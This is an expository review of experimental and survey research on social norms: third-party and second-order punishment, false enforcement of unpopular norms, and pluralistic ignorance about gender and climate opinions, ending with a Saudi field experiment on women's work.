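People who feel little guilt may still follow a norm if they expect someone to punish them for breaking it. But punishing costs something too. Suppose Ana keeps money that she should have shared with Ben, and Dina, who has no stake in the matter, can pay $1 to take $3 from Ana. If Dina cares only about her own money, she does nothing and hopes that somebody else will act. Economists call this a second-order public good, because everyone who wants people to follow the rule gains when someone enforces it, but only the enforcer pays. ("Second-order" here means a dilemma about how to solve another dilemma, and has nothing to do with beliefs.)

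Dina may also care whether others think she should punish Ana or mind her own business. Her choice can therefore depend on her beliefs about sharing, including how many people share and how many approve of it, and on her beliefs about punishing those who don't share. A norm about how to respond to rule-breakers is called a metanorm. Experiments on punishment differ in whether they study beliefs about the original rule or about the response to breaking it.

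### Beliefs that predict punishment

Čellárová and Stäbler (2024), in *Social Norm Perceptions in Third-Party Punishment*, compared three beliefs about the original rule. In their online experiment, dictators had 100 Czech koruna (about €4) and could give away 0, 10, 40 or 50. Each of 296 uninvolved people had 50 koruna to spend on punishment, and each koruna spent took three from a dictator. These punishers decided in advance how much to spend for each possible gift. About 60 per cent punished gifts of 0 and 10, about half punished a gift of 40, and around 20 per cent punished an equal split.

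The punishers also said what dictators should give, what they thought other participants had answered on average, and what they thought dictators actually gave. The last two columns show how many more punishment points went with each extra koruna in a belief, estimated with a model that accounts for the many people who spent nothing.

| Belief | Average, in koruna | Effect on its own | Effect with all three included |
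|---|---|---|---|
| What dictators should give | 29.8 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| What others think dictators should give | 24.4 | 0.19 | −0.25 |
| What dictators do give | 19.6 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Considered separately, each belief was associated with harsher punishment. When the model included all three, however, people who thought that others had higher standards punished less. Čellárová and Stäbler suggest that people who consider their own standards higher than society's feel responsible for upholding them, while people who think society's standards are already high leave that to others.

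This is plausible, but the negative effect depends on which other beliefs the model includes. With only one of the other two, the effect of perceived approval was close to zero and not significant. Controlling for related beliefs may also hide some of the influence of approval, as with Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators. The safer conclusion is that perceived approval added nothing to punishment beyond people's own views and their expectations about behaviour.

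The pattern also appeared with beliefs that people stated before punishing, so it doesn't seem to come from people adjusting their beliefs to justify what they had done. The evidence that the beliefs *caused* the punishment is weaker. Čellárová and Stäbler randomly assigned some punishers to first play as a dictator, receive money from one, or watch one. This changed all three beliefs, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

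These were also beliefs about giving, and Dina might care what others think about punishing even if she ignores what they think about giving. In the four-game study by Bašić and Verrina, participants rated punishing itself. According to Čellárová and Stäbler, these participants punished more if they approved of punishing, and also if they thought others approved of it.

### Following the crowd when punishing

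In *Conditional punishment*, Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020) studied both kinds of belief by varying how common cooperation and punishment were. Their 999 participants played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators got 18 points each, two defectors got 16 each, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 25 while the cooperator got 9. Players could then assign up to 10 deduction points to a partner who had defected. Each deduction point took 1 point from the punisher and 3 from the partner.

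Players decided how many points to assign for a range of possible behaviour in an earlier group, whose choices did not affect the players' earnings. About half of the players saw different levels of cooperation in that group, and 64 per cent of them punished in at least one case. The others saw different levels of punishment, and 55 per cent of them punished in at least one case.

Some punishers ignored the earlier group. Among those who had cooperated, the most common choice was to spend 8 points on punishment. This leaves a cooperator who had 9 points with 1, and it takes 24 points from a defector who had 25, who is also left with 1. These players seem to have wanted equal earnings, which doesn't require a belief about norms.

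Other players responded strongly to what the earlier group had done. Those whom Li and colleagues call norm enforcers assigned an average of 1.6 points when fewer than 5 per cent of that group had cooperated, and 6.3 when more than 95 per cent had. Those they call conformist punishers assigned an average of 0.8 points when the earlier group had assigned none and 6.5 when it had assigned 10, and many copied the group's average exactly. Because each player answered for all the cases, some may have varied their answers because they thought they were expected to. But the earlier group could not affect anyone's earnings, so players had no financial reason to respond to it.

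Li and colleagues then modeled how such people would affect cooperation over time. In each round, people meet in pairs and estimate from the previous round how many others cooperate and how many punish. Each person cooperates if she thinks more than half of the others punish defectors. Independent punishers always punish. Norm enforcers punish if they think more than half of people cooperate, and conformist punishers punish if they think more than half of people punish. The rest never punish, and people occasionally make mistakes.

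If mistakes are very rare and people observe everyone, the population spends nearly all its time cooperating when

share of independent punishers + ½ × (share of norm enforcers + share of conformist punishers) > ½

Suppose that 30 per cent are independent punishers and 50 per cent are of the two conditional types. The left side is 0.55, so cooperation wins in the long run. Roughly, this is because only 30 per cent punish when nobody cooperates, and 80 per cent do when everybody cooperates. The tipping point of 50 per cent is closer to 30 than to 80, so it takes fewer mistakes to start cooperation than to end it. If only 30 per cent were conditional punishers, the left side would be 0.45 and defection would win.

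In the simulations, conformist punishers were most useful for getting cooperation started and norm enforcers for maintaining it. This makes sense, because a norm enforcer starts punishing only once cooperation is common, but then continues even if she sees few others punishing. However, the model leaves out the cost of punishing, so nobody in it stops punishing because of the cost.

### Telling punishers what others do or approve of

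Li and colleagues gave participants information only about behaviour. Dimant and Gesche (2020), in *Nudging Enforcers*, compared the effects of information about behaviour and information about approval. They asked 1,240 Americans to judge people who could lie about the roll of a five-sided die. Reporting a higher number gave the roller more tickets in a lottery for $2.50 against another player, who always had three. For each of ten possible lies, the judges could take up to $1.50 from the liar at no cost to themselves.

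One group of judges received no information about other people. Another read that the majority of players in an earlier study had reported truthfully, and a third read that the majority of people in a survey thought it was right to do so. Both messages were true, but the majorities were 58 per cent of 52 players and 69 per cent of 51 respondents.

The message about behaviour raised punishment by about 3.2 percentage points of the maximum, and the message about approval raised it by about 3.0. Both estimates were only marginally significant (p < 0.10), and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Dimant and Gesche had predicted that information about behaviour would work better, since people can say that lying is wrong without giving anything up. Punishment depended far more on the lie itself. Each extra point on the die that someone falsely claimed raised punishment by about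 10 percentage points, and judges were harsher on lies that gave the liar an advantage than on lies that made up for a bad roll.

In a second experiment, 1,519 other people rated the lies in a version of the matching game. Both messages made them think that others found lying less appropriate, especially when the lie only evened out the two players' chances, where opinion was otherwise more lenient. The message about honest behaviour therefore seems to have changed beliefs about approval too, which may be why the two messages had similar effects on punishment.

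These results support a role for approval more strongly than those of Čellárová and Stäbler, but they don't contradict them. Judges who read that most people condemn lying may also have concluded that most people are honest, or come to disapprove of lying more themselves. Čellárová and Stäbler held both constant. Punishment was also free in this experiment, so a small change of opinion was enough to change a judge's decision. Dina, who has to pay to punish, might need a stronger reason.

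### When a small fine works

Information about a norm might also change how people react to the threat of punishment. In *Deviant or Wrong?*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021) studied fines too small to make a selfish person comply. An investor could send 0, 4 or 8 units to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The investor could also ask for at least half of the tripled sum. In some sessions, a trustee who ignored this request automatically lost 5 units, which did not go to the investor.

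Returning half costs a trustee 6 if they received 12, and 12 if they received 24, so paying the fine of 5 is cheaper in both cases. Some participants also read that most people in an earlier study had returned at least half, or had said that trustees should. The table shows the average share of the money that trustees returned when the investor had asked for half.

| Condition | Trustee received 12 | Trustee received 24 |
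|---|---|---|
| No fine, no message | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Fine only | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Message about approval only | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| Message about behaviour only | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Fine and message about approval | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Fine and message about behaviour | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither a fine nor a message significantly changed the average return on its own. A fine combined with a message about approval raised the average return when the trustee had received 12, while a fine combined with a message about behaviour lowered it when the trustee had received 24.

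Bicchieri's utility function can explain the improvement. If the norm is to return half, a trustee with 12 who returns nothing keeps 12 but loses 6k from breaking the norm, where k is her sensitivity to it. Without a fine, she returns 6 only if k is above 1. With the fine of 5, returning nothing is worth 12 − 5 − 6k, so she returns 6 if k is above 1/6. A small fine can therefore lead many people who care only a little about the norm to comply. For a trustee with 24, k must be above 7/12, so the fine should change fewer people's behavior.

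The function cannot explain why the fine and the message about behaviour made matters worse, so Bicchieri and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out. In one, people who were not playing endorsed a norm of returning at least what the investor had sent. That is a third of the tripled sum, less than the half that investors asked for. In the other, people doubted that the message about what most trustees had done applied to those who received 24. Such a trustee may have felt that the investor was justifying an unfair demand by citing what others had done in an easier situation.

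This fits the idea that people accept punishment when they consider it legitimate. But each condition had only about 30 to 47 trustees, who played ten rounds each. The researchers also collected extra data in the conditions with messages about behaviour after seeing surprising results there. The negative effect needs confirmation more than the positive one, which the researchers had predicted.

Trustees' behaviour also changed in a way the averages don't show. When trustees received 12, adding the fine alone raised the share who returned at least half from 40 to 66 per cent, while the share who returned something but less than half fell from 25 per cent to zero. A trustee who will be fined anyway only loses more money by sending back a little.

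### Seeing more than one norm

A request for half seems less legitimate if one third is also acceptable. Punishers may have the same doubt and hesitate to penalise someone for following a different rule. In the study that introduced the norm-drawing task, Panizza and colleagues tested whether people who see several norms in a situation are more lenient than people who see one.

They assumed that people punish in proportion to their resentment, which is the gap in appropriateness between the best action and the chosen one. An appropriate action scores 1, a neutral one 0 and an inappropriate one −1. Someone who thinks that everybody considers an equal split appropriate and keeping all the money inappropriate has a resentment of 2 towards a dictator who keeps everything.

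Now suppose Dina thinks that only half of people hold this view, while the other half think keeping everything is appropriate and an equal split is neutral. Averaging the two views gives an equal split a score of 0.5 and keeping everything a score of 0, so her resentment is only 0.5. If she instead followed whichever norm let her spend the least on punishment, she would not punish at all. Panizza and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who faced two norms chose the one that cost them less.

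In one experiment, 820 people drew the norms they thought existed and then decided how much to spend on punishing each possible action. Between 14 and 23 per cent, depending on the game, drew only one norm. Those who drew one norm with a single best action were more likely to punish actions they had not marked as appropriate (p = 0.038). They also spent 0.43 points more on average, out of a budget of 4 or 6, though the true difference could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.81 points.

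The result agrees with the theory, but the researchers did not vary how many norms participants saw, so it may be that strict people both recognise fewer norms and punish more. In the dictator games, people punished giving everything away more than any other action, even though a dictator who had done so had nothing left to take. Some participants may therefore have misunderstood the task, and they might also have drawn fewer norms.

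### Punishing people who fail to punish

*Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) reviews two earlier studies, which found that bystanders penalise an observer who lets a norm violation pass. If Dina expects this, punishing Ana may become cheaper for her than letting the violation pass. But somebody then has to pay to punish Dina, which raises the same problem of who will enforce the rule.

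Kamei and colleagues tested whether this extra level of punishment works, with 516 people at one university in England and one in India. Two players each decided whether to send 16 points to the other, which the experimenters tripled. If both sent the points, each finished with 72. If neither did, each finished with 40. If only one did, the sender finished with 24 and the other with 88. One or three observers, with 60 points each, could then spend up to 10 points on punishing a player, at the usual rate of one to three. In one version, the three observers could afterwards see one another's decisions and punish one another for them.

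In England, a lone observer punished a player who had exploited a cooperator 83 per cent of the time, and spent about 4 points on average. With three observers who could not punish one another, each spent only about 2.4. They seem to have left some of the work to the others, but the total was still higher, and it rose again when they could punish one another. These were the average earnings of a player whose partner cooperated, after punishment:

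| Observers in England | Player defects | Player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 72 |
| One | 76.3 | 70.4 |
| Three | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Three who can punish one another | 58.0 | 64.4 |

Players still earned more by exploiting a cooperator when there was one observer, but not when there were three who could punish one another, so the dilemma had become a coordination game. With three observers, a player whose partner defected earned 26.4 by defecting and 17.1 by cooperating. Cooperating was therefore worthwhile for a player who thought her partner was at least 59 per cent likely to cooperate, almost exactly the threshold in the joint project game.

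Players did not cooperate more, however. In England, 67 per cent cooperated when there was one observer, 81 per cent when there were three who could not punish one another, and 63 per cent when there were three who could. None of the differences was significant. Since everyone played only once, nobody could learn from experience how much defection now cost. When the three observers could not punish one another, each punished exploitation only 55 per cent as often as the players expected.

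The observers in England mostly punished one another in ways that supported cooperation. When an observer had punished an exploiter less than a peer had, the peer paid to punish her in 55 per cent of cases. Observers also punished peers who had spent more than they had on punishing cooperators, in just under half of cases. Someone who doesn't punish an exploiter saves money, so her peers may have punished her partly to even out their earnings. This motive can't explain why observers punished those who had penalised cooperators, since these people had already spent more than their peers, so disapproval is a better explanation in that case.

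Observers may also act differently merely because peers can see them. Čellárová and Stäbler mention a 2018 experiment by Kenju Kamei in which people punished more when another punisher observed them. In the newer experiment, observers who could punish one another could also see what the others did, while those in the ordinary group of three could not. The increase in punishment could therefore come from fear of losing money, concern about what peers would think, or both.

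In India, by contrast, lone observers punished exploiters only 37 per cent of the time, spending 1.1 points on average, and observers did not punish less when others were present. They did punish peers who had let exploiters off, but were less consistent about punishing those who had penalised cooperators. Defecting remained more profitable than cooperating in every version of the experiment. Kamei and colleagues link the difference between the countries to a theory that societies with historically close kinship ties rely less on punishment by outsiders. Comparing students at two universities can show that the English results don't hold everywhere, but it can't establish why the results differ.

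### Enforcing a norm one dislikes

If people may suffer for failing to punish, some will punish breaches of a rule they privately reject. In the wedding-feast village, everyone sanctioned families who skipped the feast, perhaps to look loyal. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, call such punishment false enforcement and demonstrate it in laboratory experiments. They argue that people do it to show that they follow the norm from conviction rather than social pressure.

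If a villager holds the feast but doesn't criticise families that skip it, her neighbours are unsure whether she believes in it or is just afraid of them. Criticising those families looks like better evidence of belief, because it takes some effort and may make enemies. Whether she does so depends on what she thinks others will conclude about her, as in the models of reputation. Her criticism also makes the feasts look more popular than they are.

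This works only if it fools observers. *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017) describes an experiment by Willer and colleagues that tested whether it does. Participants learned about three people who had each privately evaluated a text that was supposedly excellent but actually nonsense. In a public discussion, two went along with the favourable view and one dissented. The three then rated one another publicly. Participants considered someone who had gone along more sincere if he criticised the dissenter than if he rated everyone equally.

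Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out that people are often more suspicious of enforcers than this. During China's Cultural Revolution, those who accused others of disloyalty to Mao were often suspected of hiding their own. They argue that suspicion depends on whether the enforcer could have kept quiet. In the experiment, everyone had to rate everyone else, so failing to criticise the dissenter would have looked like approval. Someone who speaks up without being asked could have pretended not to notice, so observers wonder why she didn't.

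Online experiments tested this with stories about college students discussing alcohol. Enforcers aroused suspicion when they spoke up unprompted in a setting where people had reason to fear being accused of secretly breaking the norm. They seemed sincere when someone had asked for their opinion. False enforcement should therefore work best where people have to declare a position, such as at a loyalty meeting. Elsewhere, fear of looking suspicious may keep even true believers quiet, so a popular norm gets too little enforcement.

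Whether an unpopular norm spreads may also depend on how much of the community people can see. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) begins with Hans Christian Andersen's tale of the emperor's new clothes, in which citizens praise a robe that doesn't exist because they fear that others will think them stupid or unfit for office. In the paper's computer model, a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. The norm never took over when everyone could see everyone else, but when people could see only their immediate neighbours, it could take hold in one place and spread from there.

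Intuitively, one fanatic among a person's four neighbours is harder to ignore than ten among a thousand people. If that person gives in and begins to enforce the norm, her other neighbours come under pressure too. In the model, adding fanatics made such cascades less likely, and so did adding links between distant parts of the network, though either might seem likely to speed them up.

### Who people expect to react

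Someone thinking of breaking a norm has to guess whether anyone will react. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 Americans what observers would and should do in 450 everyday situations, such as a person wearing a friend's underwear. The observer could be someone close to the rule-breaker, an acquaintance or a stranger.

| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the person |
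|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Colleague, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People therefore expect most strangers to do nothing when someone breaks a norm. Rai and colleagues suggest that strangers lack the standing to intervene, and that confronting someone they don't know might itself break a norm. Participants also expected observers to gossip more than they thought observers should. Gossip may be a common way of enforcing norms even though people disapprove of it.

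The researchers put the same questions to six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected none, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, although the three larger commercial models and one of the open ones predicted inaction more often for strangers. The researchers scored predictions of whether an observer would react on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The models averaged about 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for acquaintances and 0.48 for strangers.

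Rai and colleagues describe this as a test of "second-order" reasoning, meaning reasoning about metanorms. The label can mislead because neither question measures what people think others believe. The question about what an observer would do measures a first-order belief, and the question about what she should do measures a personal opinion. The study also compares the models' answers with human predictions rather than with how observers actually behaved. Rai and colleagues note that people may expect more punishment than they would face, in which case the models exaggerate an existing error.

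## Surveys of the gap between opinions and beliefs about opinions

Experimenters can tell participants what other people think, but outside the laboratory people have to form their own impressions. Surveys can measure how accurate these impressions are. As in the two-step method, researchers ask people to give their own view and guess what share of a group holds it. They then compare the average guess with the actual share.

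Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 research on student drinking is a well-known early example. Students said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was. This can't be true of students in general, since the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports that most students also thought their peers were uniformly more comfortable than they themselves were. When Prentice and Miller followed some students over a semester, the men's own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, but the women's did not.

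Pluralistic ignorance, strictly defined, means that people are wrong about which side has the majority, though many researchers use the term for any gap between actual and perceived opinion. If 90 per cent of people support something and the average guess is 70 per cent, people underestimate support but still know which side has the majority. The average guess would have to be below 50 per cent to meet the strict definition.

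### How common the errors are

*Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviews 81 papers with more than a million observations of 434 perceptions. Many are guesses about other people's opinions, but some concern incomes, voting or the number of immigrants.

Their main analysis, of 53 papers, counts a guess as correct if it is within half a standard deviation of the truth. By this measure, only a fifth of the questions drew correct guesses from more than half of respondents. But the test is hard to pass if the standard deviation is that of the guesses. Even if guesses were normally distributed around the truth, only 38 per cent would count as correct.

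The direction of the errors is better evidence. Random errors should fall about equally above and below the truth, but for about 80 per cent of the perceptions, at least one and a half times as many people erred in one direction as in the other. In the United States, more than 11 people overestimated the share of immigrants for every one who underestimated it.

People were usually more accurate about their own group than about others, but this comparison comes from only eight papers, five of which cover Democrats' and Republicans' views of each other. In 17 papers that recorded respondents' own attitudes or behaviour, people tended to think that members of their own group resembled them and that members of other groups were the opposite. Simple projection would explain the first belief but not the second.

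Published studies may exaggerate how common misperceptions are, because researchers tend to study beliefs they suspect are wrong. Bursztyn and Yang included papers whether or not they reported misperceptions, but they accept that journals may have favored papers that did.

### Support for women's work in 60 countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, used the Gallup World Poll to survey 66,214 people in 60 countries. Each person gave an opinion on one of two statements, chosen at random. One was that women should have the freedom to work outside the home, and the other was that governments and companies should give women priority when hiring for leadership positions. Respondents then guessed how many of 100 random women and 100 random men in their country would agree. These are the averages across countries:

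| Statement | Whose opinion | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work | Women's | 94% | 81% |
| Freedom to work | Men's | 88% | 60% |
| Priority in hiring | Women's | 73% | about 73% |
| Priority in hiring | Men's | 60% | 42% |

People underestimated support for women's freedom to work in every country surveyed, by 20.6 percentage points on average. They underestimated men's support by 28.6 points and women's by 13.1. The overall gap ranged from about 7 points in Indonesia and Egypt to 33 in Tanzania.

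Underestimation is widespread, but most of it is not pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. A majority in every country supported women's freedom to work, and respondents guessed, on average, that about 71 per cent of people did. Still, in many countries a sizeable share of respondents mistook the minority view for the majority view.

People underestimated support for the hiring policy by 9 points on average but overestimated it in 20 countries, by as much as 20 points in Poland. Overestimates were typical in countries with more gender equality, where fewer people favoured the policy.

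### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Someone who has no idea how many people agree with a view may just guess 50 per cent. When true support is 90 per cent, a guess can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Both problems make people appear to underestimate support for popular views and overestimate support for unpopular ones, even if they have no firm beliefs about how many people agree.

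When people in the Czech Republic and India guessed how many others favoured giving women priority in hiring, their average guesses were closer to 50 per cent than actual support was. In the Czech Republic, 28 per cent favoured it and the average guess was about 47 per cent. In India, 94 per cent favoured it and the average guess was about 63 per cent. Across all 60 countries, each extra percentage point of actual support went with only 0.25 points more in perceived support, compared with 0.69 points for freedom to work.

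Bursztyn and colleagues call this minority overweighting and suggest causes besides uncertainty. News reports may give both sides equal time, a small group may be unusually vocal, or people may remember what opinion used to be. The pattern remained when they left out round-number answers such as 50, but they acknowledge that measurement error could produce some of it. In a few of the studies Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, respondents said how confident they were, and the confident ones were more accurate. Some of the wrong answers therefore probably came from people who knew they were guessing.

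The drift also explains how people can project their own views onto others and still underestimate support. In a simplified version of the model that Bursztyn and colleagues use, a person's guess is

actual support ± γ + λ × (50 − actual support)

where γ is the strength of projection, added by supporters and subtracted by opponents, and λ is the pull towards the middle. Suppose that actual support is 90, γ is 5 and λ is 0.4. Supporters guess 79 and opponents guess 69, so each group leans towards its own view. The average guess is 78, which is 12 points too low.

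But a pull towards the middle can't explain how people see men. If it applied equally to both sexes, it would make the perceived difference between them smaller than the real one. Women's support for freedom to work was 6 points higher than men's, yet people thought it was about 22 points higher. The fitted line implies that people would see an 18-point difference even in a country where none existed. They seem to stereotype men as opponents of women's work.

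Drift towards the middle of the scale also cannot push a guess past the middle, yet on average 60 per cent of men favoured giving women priority in hiring, while people guessed 42 per cent. Bursztyn and Yang found that, across their studies, people were no more accurate when the truth lay near the middle, and their errors were no less one-sided. The studies are varied enough that differences between topics could hide a modest drift, but drift is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

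### Climate opinions in the United States and elsewhere

Americans' beliefs about climate policy fit the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance well. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey that asked 6,119 adults to estimate national support for four policies. Between 66 and 80 per cent of Americans supported each policy, but the average guesses ranged from 37 to 43 per cent. For a carbon tax whose revenue would reduce other taxes, actual support was 67 per cent and the average guess was 37 per cent.

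Many people answered about 50 or about 25. A guess of 50 may only mean that someone doesn't know, but that is less likely to explain a guess of 25, because 75 is just as round and much closer to the truth. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, but both groups put support below half.

The figures for actual support come from separate polls that used the same descriptions of the policies. Sparkman and colleagues argue that any flattering wording should therefore have raised people's guesses about others' support as well as the support itself. This assumes that people allow for the effect of wording on others. The description of the Green New Deal, for example, promised jobs and a stronger economy without mentioning a cost. A reader may have agreed with it, then based her guess about others on the arguments she had heard in the news. Part of the gap could be a difference between people's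 opinions of a short description and their opinions of a policy that people argue about.

Elsewhere, people don't always underestimate how many others hold beliefs about climate change that environmentalists would welcome. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants estimated what percentage of their fellow citizens would choose each of five answers, with the estimates adding up to 100: climate change is mainly human-caused, it is partly human-caused, it is not human-caused, it is not happening, or "don't know".

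In seven of the 11 countries, people underestimated how many others thought climate change was mainly human-caused. The gap was 12.3 percentage points in Brazil and 1.2 in Canada, where it could be due to chance. In the other four countries, people overestimated how many others thought this, by 3.8 points in Indonesia and 17.3 in China. People in all 11 countries underestimated how many others thought climate change was partly human-caused, and the largest gap was 29.1 points, in China.

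In the Chinese poll that Geiger and colleagues used for comparison, 23 per cent chose "mainly" and 64 per cent chose "partly", while participants' average guesses were about 40 and 35. Participants seem to have known that most people saw some human influence, but not how those people divided between the two answers, so they guessed a roughly even split. Combining the two answers removes this problem, and people then underestimated belief in human-caused climate change in every country, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil.

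Even the combined gap may be partly due to how the task was set up. Someone who divided 100 evenly among five positions would give these two only 40 per cent in total, when the true figures were 71 to 88. They would also greatly overestimate the share who thought climate change wasn't happening, which was 5 per cent or less in every country. The American results are stronger evidence of a mistaken belief about the majority, because people judged each policy separately and their average guesses were still below 50 per cent.

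### When people overstate their own support

If people overstate their own support, correct guesses about others' support will look too low, as in the two-step method. Geiger and colleagues examined data from 55 countries on willingness to give 1 per cent of household income every month to fight global warming. People underestimated others' stated willingness by 28 points on average. But respondents didn't have to give any money if they said yes, so some who doubted that others would pay may have been right.

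The gender study tested for such exaggeration in several ways. In almost all countries, respondents' answers were unrelated to the interviewer's gender. Some people guessed how many others would *say* they agreed, while others guessed how many would *truly* agree, and the two groups gave very similar answers. So people did not expect others to exaggerate much, but they could have been wrong about that too.

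In a separate survey of 1,006 Americans, some answered the hiring question directly and others used a method that concealed their individual answers. Support was 35 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other. The difference was not significant (p = 0.589), but the estimate is imprecise, so the survey could have missed an exaggeration of around 10 points.

Exaggeration would have to be much larger than that to explain the results for men. Their true average support for women's freedom to work would have to be 60 per cent rather than the reported 88, so nearly a third of the men who said they agreed would have been lying. That seems unlikely in most of the 60 countries, though tests in the United States cannot rule it out in places where the question is more sensitive. The problem also varies by topic, and Bursztyn and Yang cite research on social distancing during the COVID-19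 pandemic in which the pressure to give an approved answer mattered.

### Whose opinions people have in mind

Survey respondents who are asked about "Americans" may picture different groups, such as their neighbours or people on television. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* explains that the people whose answers supply the true figure also have to represent the group that respondents are guessing about. Participants in Geiger and colleagues' study came from online panels, and 57.5 per cent had a university degree. They guessed about whole countries, but in China, India, Indonesia and Thailand the comparison poll represented only adults who were online.

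People should judge opinion more accurately in a smaller, more familiar group. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a 2026 study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, predicts smaller errors among people who have direct contact with the group in question. But Americans in the climate study were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the whole country, perhaps because a state is still too large for personal contact to help much.

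In *Norms, Beliefs, and Networks*, Gulzar, Khan and Sonnet (2026) studied much smaller groups, 37 rural communities of about 132 households each in Pakistan's Peshawar district. In 2019, interviewers questioned the male and female heads of 3,738 households separately. They asked whether women should be able to take part in politics, then how many of 10 typical women and 10 typical men in the village would agree.

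| Statement about women | Whose opinion | Agreed | Women's guess | Men's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should discuss politics publicly | Women's | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Should discuss politics publicly | Men's | 76% | 58% | 40% |
| Should have the right to vote | Women's | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| Should have the right to vote | Men's | 94% | 64% | 59% |
| Should be able to run for office | Women's | 83% | 65% | 54% |
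| Should be able to run for office | Men's | 85% | 58% | 47% |

Everyone underestimated support, even though they were judging people in their own village. Men were most wrong about other men, whose support they underestimated by 35 to 38 points. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, by contrast, people usually judged their own group more accurately. The men's error is pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because most men thought women should be able to discuss politics in public and run for office, but guessed on average that most other men disagreed.

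The comparison is closer than in national surveys but still imperfect. Household heads are often the oldest members of their families, so they may not match the "typical" villagers that respondents had in mind. The analysis also leaves out almost a quarter of households, because the interviewers did not reach both heads. Neither problem seems large enough to explain gaps of more than 30 points.

Gulzar and colleagues also asked women and men which other households they dealt with. On average, a household had about eight such connections, but the man and woman shared only about one in sixteen of them. A woman's guesses about men's views were unrelated to the views of the man in her own household (a correlation of −0.02). Her guesses about women's views correlated modestly (0.22) with the views of women she was connected to. She may have learned about village opinion from these women, or she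 may have chosen friends who agreed with her and assumed other women did too.

### Correcting the guesses

People who are only unsure of a number should be easy to correct. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, information or other treatments moved beliefs in the intended direction in every study but one, and at least halfway to the truth in about 40 per cent of the studies.

Behaviour changed less. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang calculated a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who changed their behaviour among those who could still be persuaded. Suppose 40 per cent of people sign up for a service without any information and 46 per cent do so when everyone receives it. Of the 60 people in every hundred who would not have signed up without the information, 6 now do, so the rate is 10 per cent.

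About a third of the studies had rates above 10 per cent, and most of those measured behaviour immediately after the treatment. The rate was 23 per cent in a study of attitudes to immigration that measured its outcome immediately, and 0.4 per cent in a study of Italian voters that waited more than a week. The effect may fade, but the studies also differed in their topics and methods. Few researchers had measured the same people's behaviour both immediately and later.

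Geiger and colleagues told half of their participants the true share of people in their country who believed in human-caused climate change. The information may have made participants who shared that belief very slightly more willing to express their opinion to strangers. The estimated effect was a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the range of plausible values included zero. It did not make them more willing to change their lifestyle or more supportive of government action.

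A follow-up with 219 Brazilians tested whether people had ignored the information. Those who saw the true figure gave estimates about 11 points higher than those who did not, so people can revise their beliefs about others, at least in Brazil. But learning that others believe in climate change doesn't tell a person whether those others are cutting their own emissions or expect her to cut hers.

### Why a gap does not show that beliefs sustain a norm

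In the wedding-feast village, a family holds a feast if it thinks that more than 40 per cent of its neighbours will object to skipping one. If 60 per cent object and the family believes that 80 per cent do, its belief is wrong by 20 points, but it would still hold the feast if it knew the true figure. If 30 per cent object and the family believes that 50 per cent do, the error is the same size, but correcting it would lead the family to skip the feast. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey that measures only the gap, because it doesn't show people's thresholds.

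As with child marriage, the behaviour may also have causes unrelated to what others think, such as a lack of jobs or childcare. Almost all the men in the Pakistani villages said that women should have the right to vote, but this does not show whether they would let their own wives travel to a polling station, or whether they would punish anyone who did.

The gap can even result from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If few women work because jobs are scarce, people may still conclude that most men disapprove, and so underestimate men's support for women working.

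In the gender study, women who thought more people supported women's freedom to work were more likely to work for an employer. After controlling for her own view, age, marital status and education, a woman whose estimate of support was 20 points higher was only about 1.2 points more likely to do so. Her belief may have encouraged her to work, but she may also have formed it by meeting supportive people at work. To find out which came first, researchers have to change what people believe and see whether their behaviour changes, as one team did with husbands in Saudi Arabia.

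## Field experiments that change beliefs about others

By custom, a Saudi husband usually has the final say on whether his wife takes a job. In a 2018 survey of young married Saudi men, 43 per cent said their wives worked, but only 4 per cent had wives who worked outside the home. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether husbands were reluctant to let their wives work outside the home because they underestimated how many other men approved of it.

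### Husbands in Riyadh

The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 for sessions of about 30 in a Riyadh hotel. The men in each session came from the same area and on average knew half of the others. They reported anonymously, on their phones, whether they thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, and the most accurate guesser won $20.

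Of these men, 87 per cent agreed, but their average guess of that share was 63 per cent. The average man already thought that a majority agreed, so this is not pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

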